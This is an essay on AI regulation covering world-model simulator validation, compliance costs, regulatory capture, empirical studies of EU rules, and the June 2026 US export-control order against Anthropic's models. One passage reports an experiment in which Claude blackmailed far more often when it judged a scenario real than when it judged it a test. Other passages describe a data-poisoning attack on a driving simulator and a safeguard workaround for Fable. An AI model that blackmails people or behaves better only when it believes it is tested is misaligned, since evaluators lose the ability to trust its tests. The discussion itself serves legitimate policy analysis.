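Zhang and colleagues also give a good reason to regulate before deployment. Rules for language models usually cover what a system says, and rules for agents cover what it may do. World models also raise the question of whether a simulated environment is accurate enough for its purpose. If it isn't, every system trained in it can inherit the error.

The brief gives the example of a simulator that understates how easily cars skid on wet roads. A braking car needs a distance of

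v² ÷ (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ measures the grip of the road and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose the simulator sets μ at 0.7 for a wet road, while the true figure is 0.4. At 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour, the simulated car stops in 29 metres and the real one in 51. A car that learned to leave a gap of 35 metres would pass every test in the simulator. On a real road it would hit a stationary obstacle at about 40 kilometres an hour.

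Testing the car in the same simulator can't reveal the problem. In the earlier calculation for Alder, m was the probability that a test misses a dangerous model. Here m is 1, so the test prevents none of the loss, however quick and cheap it is. A few braking tests on a real wet track would reveal the mistake before the carmaker sold any cars.

The problem becomes more serious when many companies use the same simulator. If ten carmakers licensed this one and each sold 10,000 cars, the expected number of crashes on the first wet day would rise from ten to 100. Each carmaker might investigate its own software without suspecting the simulator. Checking the simulator once would be cheaper than having ten companies search for the same fault. This is similar to Ritchie's argument for regulating models.

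Tran describes three studies that found faults of this kind:

- An analysis of leading world models for driving and robotics found cars that changed course for no physical reason, objects that passed through barriers and collisions with no visible effect. No model averaged more than 3 out of 4 on the researchers' safety criteria.
- A study using the Physics-IQ benchmark found essentially no correlation between how realistic a model's videos looked and how well they followed the laws of physics.
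- In February 2026, researchers reported that they had corrupted the inputs to a driving simulator. Their targeted attacks succeeded up to 55% of the time, and the resulting videos still looked normal. When the researchers used those videos as training data, a system's ability to detect objects fell by about 4% and its planning worsened by about 20%.

The Physics-IQ result concerns video generators, which resemble generative world models but don't respond to actions, so it is weaker evidence about Genie 3 or its successors. Some of the models in these studies are also out of date. Even so, Zhang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that leading models still failed to maintain basic physical consistency. The February result is the most worrying for regulators, because someone who tested only whether the system could see other cars would have found a small decline and missed a much larger decline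 in its driving decisions.

Simulators can also mislead people who test agents for bad behaviour. Tran cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude used blackmail 55.1% of the time when it judged a scenario to be real, but only 6.5% of the time when it judged the scenario to be a test. That experiment used text alone. An agent with a good model of the physical world might become better at recognising simulations, for example by noticing objects that pass through barriers.

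A duty to validate simulators would be hard to design, because whether a simulator is accurate enough depends on its use. One that is good enough for a warehouse may be useless for an icy road, and its developer can't test it for every use. A workable rule might require the developer to publish the conditions in which it has compared the simulator with reality, such as dry roads at up to 50 kilometres an hour. A carmaker that wanted to rely on the simulator in other conditions would have to do its own comparison.

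That would be an upstream duty, because it falls on the simulator's developer before any car reaches the road, and it wouldn't depend on compute or spending. The developer could also use field results to correct the simulator. But a law that applied only when someone licensed the simulator wouldn't cover a carmaker that built its own, so the car's approval process would have to require the same evidence.

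Nobody yet has a reliable general method for validating world models. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the available benchmarks and found that none gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026) quotes Li as saying that leading models now get nearly perfect scores on simulated tasks but remain unreliable in the real world. It recommends that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology develop better methods and that existing safety regulators keep requiring rigorous field tests in the meantime.

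Field tests can't replace simulators entirely. A city buying a self-driving shuttle wants to know what the shuttle will do if a child runs out from behind a lorry in fog, and it can't safely stage that scene hundreds of times. The most useful simulator often belongs to the company selling the shuttle, because it reflects private details of the vehicle's sensors and past failures. Zhang and colleagues want agencies to secure the right to examine the seller's simulator as part of the purchase. Without that right, the city would have to trust the simulator's results for rare emergencies it couldn't test on the road.

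## What each approach does to innovation

Complying with AI rules costs money, as it does with rules for cars. A carmaker that had to compare its simulator with real roads would spend money before it sold a car, and might raise its prices or drop a feature to recover the cost. Development rules and use rules for AI impose such costs on different people at different times.

### Who pays

A law that delays a model's release also delays the gains to everyone who would have used it. People who favour rules on models leave out this cost when they say that a few developers can do the compliance work for everyone else. Suppose that Alder has 20,000 business customers, and that each would gain $2,000 a month by switching to it from an older model. A month's delay would cost the developer $40 million, as before, and the customers another $40 million in total. A use rule might instead take each customer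 ten hours of paperwork a month, at $50 an hour. The table compares the costs, using invented figures.

| Rule | Who pays | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| One-month wait before release | Developer and customers, half each | $80 million |
| Paperwork for all 20,000 customers | Customers | $120 million |
| Paperwork for the 1,000 customers in high-risk work | Those customers | $6 million |
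| Security and reporting duties that cause no delay | Developer | $5 million |

The cost of a use rule therefore depends mostly on how many people it covers, while the cost of a release rule depends mostly on how long and how often it makes people wait. If the developer released three such models a year, the waits would cost $240 million a year.

Estimates of the compliance burden vary widely. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) describes a survey of 15 practitioners, seven of whom (47%) spent less than ten hours a month on obligations under laws such as the EU's AI Act and the GDPR. They answered before the AI Act's high-risk duties had begun. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs.

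Some customers could not do the paperwork however many hours they spent on it. Texas's HB 1709, the bill that might have required an impact assessment for a job advertisement on social media, would have asked employers how AI systems built by other companies worked. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that even expert AI researchers might struggle with some of the questions, and that some companies would have given up on AI rather than answer them. Their example of a small business makes the bill sound harsher than it was because, by their own account, it did not apply to users that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small. Only larger employers would have had to answer the questions.

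They also worry that if every new use of AI needs a written assessment, senior managers will probably choose which uses to allow, and a clerk who thinks of a better way to handle invoices won't be able to simply try it. They rely on the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the economic gains from a general-purpose technology often come from its spread rather than its invention. It spreads best when many people experiment. If Ding is right, paperwork for 20,000 ordinary businesses could hold back growth more than the same amount of paperwork at five laboratories. But this is a reason to keep the list of regulated uses short, and it hardly applies to the triage tool, which nobody wants clinics to improvise.

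Moving the duties to the developer would still leave customers with some of the work. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, point out that one model can help an employer choose staff, write children's stories and draft legal documents. The main worries are bias in the first case, unsuitable content in the second, and invented facts or leaked secrets in the third. The model's size and training compute are the same in all three, so a rule based on them applies broadly but is poorly targeted at any particular harm. Results also depend on how each customer adapts and prompts the model, so a law firm would still have to check Alder's citations after the developer had passed every general test.

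### How companies might respond

Rules also affect what companies build, test and sell. Critics predict that companies will stop just below legal thresholds, avoid looking for dangers, switch to designs the law doesn't name, or move abroad.

If companies were stopping just below compute thresholds, the training totals of their models would cluster just under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Developers publish too few totals for anyone to check, so the prediction that companies will do this is based on argument rather than data. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two models of that name, is an exception and puts the larger model at 4.6 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold for the riskiest models. A model that far below the threshold is not evidence about companies close to it, but it does suggest that a smaller developer can calculate its total and establish that the strictest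 duties don't apply.

Companies have a reason not to look for dangers if a discovery brings new duties or a fine. Figueroa and colleagues derived a similar result in their model, but nobody has measured the effect directly, since nobody can count the tests that companies decided not to run. Some behaviour suggests otherwise. Anthropic, for example, disclosed the break-ins it found in its own evaluation records after the Hugging Face intrusion, though it was under intense public attention that a less famous company would not have felt. Triggers based on a company's size or a model's compute largely avoid this disincentive to test.

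The evidence that rules redirect research is stronger, although it comes from other industries. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) cites studies in which carbon prices shifted patents from combustion to clean technologies. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act by 2025, but they give earlier examples of producers who redesigned crops and cars to fit a more convenient legal category. Carbon prices steered research well because they charged for the pollution itself. A compute threshold applies to an input instead, so a company can use less compute and build something equally dangerous.

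Regulation probably did not prompt the development of reasoning models, which depend less on training compute. OpenAI released o1 almost a year before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began, and it had a commercial reason to want a model better at mathematics and coding. Companies may have more legal reasons to prefer such designs in future.

Tomić and Dragičević also tested the claim that regulation drives European talent to America, by comparing where AI inventors lived with where the companies that applied for their patents were based. In 2022, European companies applied for the equivalent of 98.3 patents on inventions made in the United States, and American companies for 76.6 on inventions made in the EU. The balance had favoured European companies every year since 2018, though by a shrinking margin. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparison misses people who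 left. A French engineer who moves to California and joins an American company counts as an American inventor.

There is better evidence that companies keep products out of a market than that they move research abroad. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Europeans did not get the model, but Meta did not have to move any research. Moving a laboratory from Paris to Texas wouldn't help a company escape the Act, because its duties on general-purpose models apply to companies that sell in Europe. Companies could more easily avoid a training licence by moving, unless the country also barred models trained elsewhere without one.

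### The charge of regulatory capture

LeCun warned in 2023 that regulating AI research would help the largest companies capture their regulators. Three years later David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

The charge can mean that rules burden newcomers more than established companies. Suppose security and reporting duties cost every company $5 million a year. That is 0.25% of the revenue of Alder's developer, but more than 8% of the budget of Birch, the 40-person virology firm. Alder's developer might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety.

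Defenders of high regulatory thresholds usually argue that they spare start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a spending threshold would reduce the pressure towards market concentration and let the government focus its few experts where it needs them most. Under SB 53, Birch would have almost no obligations. Amodei's plan would place Anthropic under the same restrictions as its largest competitors.

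Such exemptions answer much of the objection, but a start-up that grows will become subject to the duties just as it begins to compete with the leading companies. Rules on other companies can also hurt exempt ones. *America should not imprison frontier AI*, a July 2026 editorial in The Economist, notes that many American AI firms and researchers rely on cheap Chinese open models. If the United States banned those models, a start-up that owed no duties itself could lose the model it had built its product on.

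Capture can also mean that companies gain influence over the regulator, and a revenue threshold does nothing to prevent that. The threshold may even make such influence easier to gain, since an agency that supervises only five companies will hear mostly from those five. The Economist recommends that elected leaders decide how much risk to accept and leave the testing to an industry body under government oversight, as in finance and electric power. Such a body would have expertise that governments lack, but its experts would come largely from the leading laboratories and might write tests that suit their employers' models.

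Rules on use can also favour large companies. A compliance bill of €400,000 would be trivial for a large software company that sells recruitment tools, but could put the small firm that sold the CV sorter out of business. LeCun's complaint therefore applies to any rule with a high fixed cost.

### What studies have measured

Most of the AI Act's duties are new or have not yet taken effect, so researchers have had to ask companies for their impressions, look for reactions to the Act's announcement, or study older laws.

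The App Association, a trade group, commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 small technology firms. Nearly 60% of the European firms said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of the American firms (Jones, 2025, *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). The United States had no comparable federal AI law, so most of the delays Europeans reported may have had other causes. A third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features, largely because of data handling and safety checks. Legislators presumably wanted some of those changes.

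Developers who share open models seem less concerned with the Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched more than five million records on Hugging Face, including model descriptions, discussions and edits, and found about 1,500 that mentioned it, or three in every 10,000. The Act may not affect most of these developers, or they may be ignoring it. Some of the mentions were complaints about alleged violations, which suggests that users help police compliance.

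Tomić and Dragičević looked for a fall in innovation by counting AI patent applications to the European Patent Office. In 2021, the year the European Commission proposed the AI Act, applications from the EU were 97.9% above their average for the previous five years, compared with 78.6% for American applications and 102.3% for those from the rest of the world.

Europe spends a smaller share of its income on research than the United States does. By one estimate, regulation explains about 2% of the gap, with a plausible range from below zero to almost 10%. In the same analysis, fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding each explained between a third and a half.

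These results count against the idea that European innovation is collapsing under regulation, but they barely test the AI Act. The patent comparison covers only one year after the Act was proposed, and the Act became law three years after the proposal. Patents filed in 2021 mostly reflect earlier research. The second analysis measures regulation with a general index of product-market rules. The EU also spent heavily on chips and digital technology in the same period, and Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that they can't separate the Act's effect from that of the spending.

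*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) used six years of data to compare approvals and patents for AI medical devices before and after the Act's announcement. It found no sustained, statistically significant change in either. But the Act's duties for medical devices don't start until August 2028, so manufacturers had not yet paid for most of the compliance work.

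### Evidence from privacy and medical devices

Researchers have studied how the GDPR, in force since 2018, affected investment. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, describes an analysis of 97,717 venture capital deals from 2014 to 2019. After the law took effect, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, an estimated loss of about $1.6 billion a year. New companies and those that relied on data suffered most. European investors did not cut back significantly, and the decline in American investment shrank over time.

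Something else might have made Europe less attractive to investors in 2018. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), the current version of the study, guards against this with a triple-difference design. It compares the change in Europe's data-heavy industries with the change in its other industries, then subtracts the same comparison for the United States. A general European slump would affect both groups of European industries, and a worldwide loss of interest in data companies would affect both continents, so both effects would cancel out. The study finds a 19.2% relative fall in European financing rounds that had American investors but no European ones.

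According to the NBER, some American investors found a European partner instead of leaving, and joint deals became more common. A partner who knows the local rules can presumably judge the legal risk better. So the 19.2% figure doesn't measure the fall in total funding, though the first version's estimate of lost funding suggests that Europeans were still worse off.

Privacy law covers almost any company that handles personal data, including start-ups with no revenue, so its scope is much closer to that of HB 1709 than SB 53. The GDPR studies are therefore a good reason to worry about broad duties on ordinary companies, but only weak evidence that duties starting at $500 million in revenue would have the same effect. They also measure only investment, so they can't show whether the gain in privacy was worth the lost investment.

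Medical devices are a closer analogy to compulsory testing before release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts devices in three classes. Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need full approval, Class II devices usually need a lighter review, and most Class I devices need none. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares device types that the FDA moved to a lower class with types that it did not.

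After the FDA relaxed its rules, companies developed more and better technologies, and smaller, less experienced firms gained most. Fiedler reports in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* that for devices moved from Class III to Class II, patents rose by 15 a year from a base of eight, and new devices by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5. Severe adverse events did not increase overall, and Rogers found that they fell for mature technologies and where companies faced more liability. Fiedler describes the results on adverse events as mixed and somewhat noisy.

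This is the strongest evidence here that testing before release can hold back useful products, and it supports Howell's preference for dealing with harm afterwards. But the FDA relaxed its rules for types of device that doctors had already used for years. A regulator that did the same for AI would test the first models with a new ability and exempt later ones once people had enough experience with such models. Rogers's results also depend on liability and technical standards replacing official review. Liability would deter a developer less if it couldn't pay for a disaster, and standards for frontier models are still new.

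### What a six-week pause costs

Amodei's November essay describes a voluntary pause at Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and that no security incident forced the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up almost half of it.

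A company that pauses loses its lead only if its competitors keep going. If a law made every American developer wait six weeks, none would fall behind another, which helps explain why a company that wants to slow down might ask for regulation. The public would still wait longer for better models, and American developers would lose ground to developers abroad. Based on AISI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking, a six-week pause would use up between a fifth and a third of that gap.

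Delaying the start of pretraining by six weeks, as Anthropic did, may cost a company less than a six-week ban on release. Anthropic chose when to delay, and its engineers and chips could do other work in the meantime. If a government blocked a finished model, the company couldn't sell what it had invested in until the order ended. Part of Anthropic's delay also went to security work that it would have wanted sooner or later, so not all of the six weeks was lost.

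### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

A company can't plan for an order with no published criteria the way it can for a six-week pause it has chosen. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump set up his voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department required a licence for two models that Anthropic had already released.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. The law firm calls the step unprecedented and says it raised uncertainty for both AI and cloud-computing companies.

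Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, because it saw no other way to comply. Officials had told the company about a way to get around Fable's safeguards, which Anthropic described as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, this method had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

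That account comes from a company defending its product. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* analysed it, so outsiders could not check whether the danger justified a recall.

The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers were calling America's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

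For Alder's developer, a 19-day shutdown would cost about $25 million at the earlier rate of $40 million a month. Customers would also have to decide whether to rely on the model again. Suppose a payroll company would lose $1.5 million if Alder became unavailable overnight, and could keep a second model ready for $100,000 a year. The backup is worth buying if the chance of a shutdown is above about 6.7% a year. Before June, many companies would have put the chance much lower. The Economist now advises other countries to make sure their businesses can switch easily to non-American models in non-American data centres. If they did, American developers would lose some customers.

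Opponents of regulation can cite the episode as an example of what officials do with the power to stop a model. But the government intervened without a statute for the purpose, using an export law in a way it never had before. Without an AI law, Anthropic had no published standard to meet in advance and didn't know how long the order would last. The company says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

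A better procedure could still do damage if officials held models back for too long. The Economist argues that societies adapt best when AI improves gradually. If regulators withheld several generations of models as strong as Mythos, the few people with access would gain great power, and everyone else would face all the improvements at once when the restrictions ended. The Economist prefers evaluating models and then releasing them in stages, starting with trusted institutions. The Commerce Department partly followed this approach in late June, when it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 about a week before it lifted the controls.
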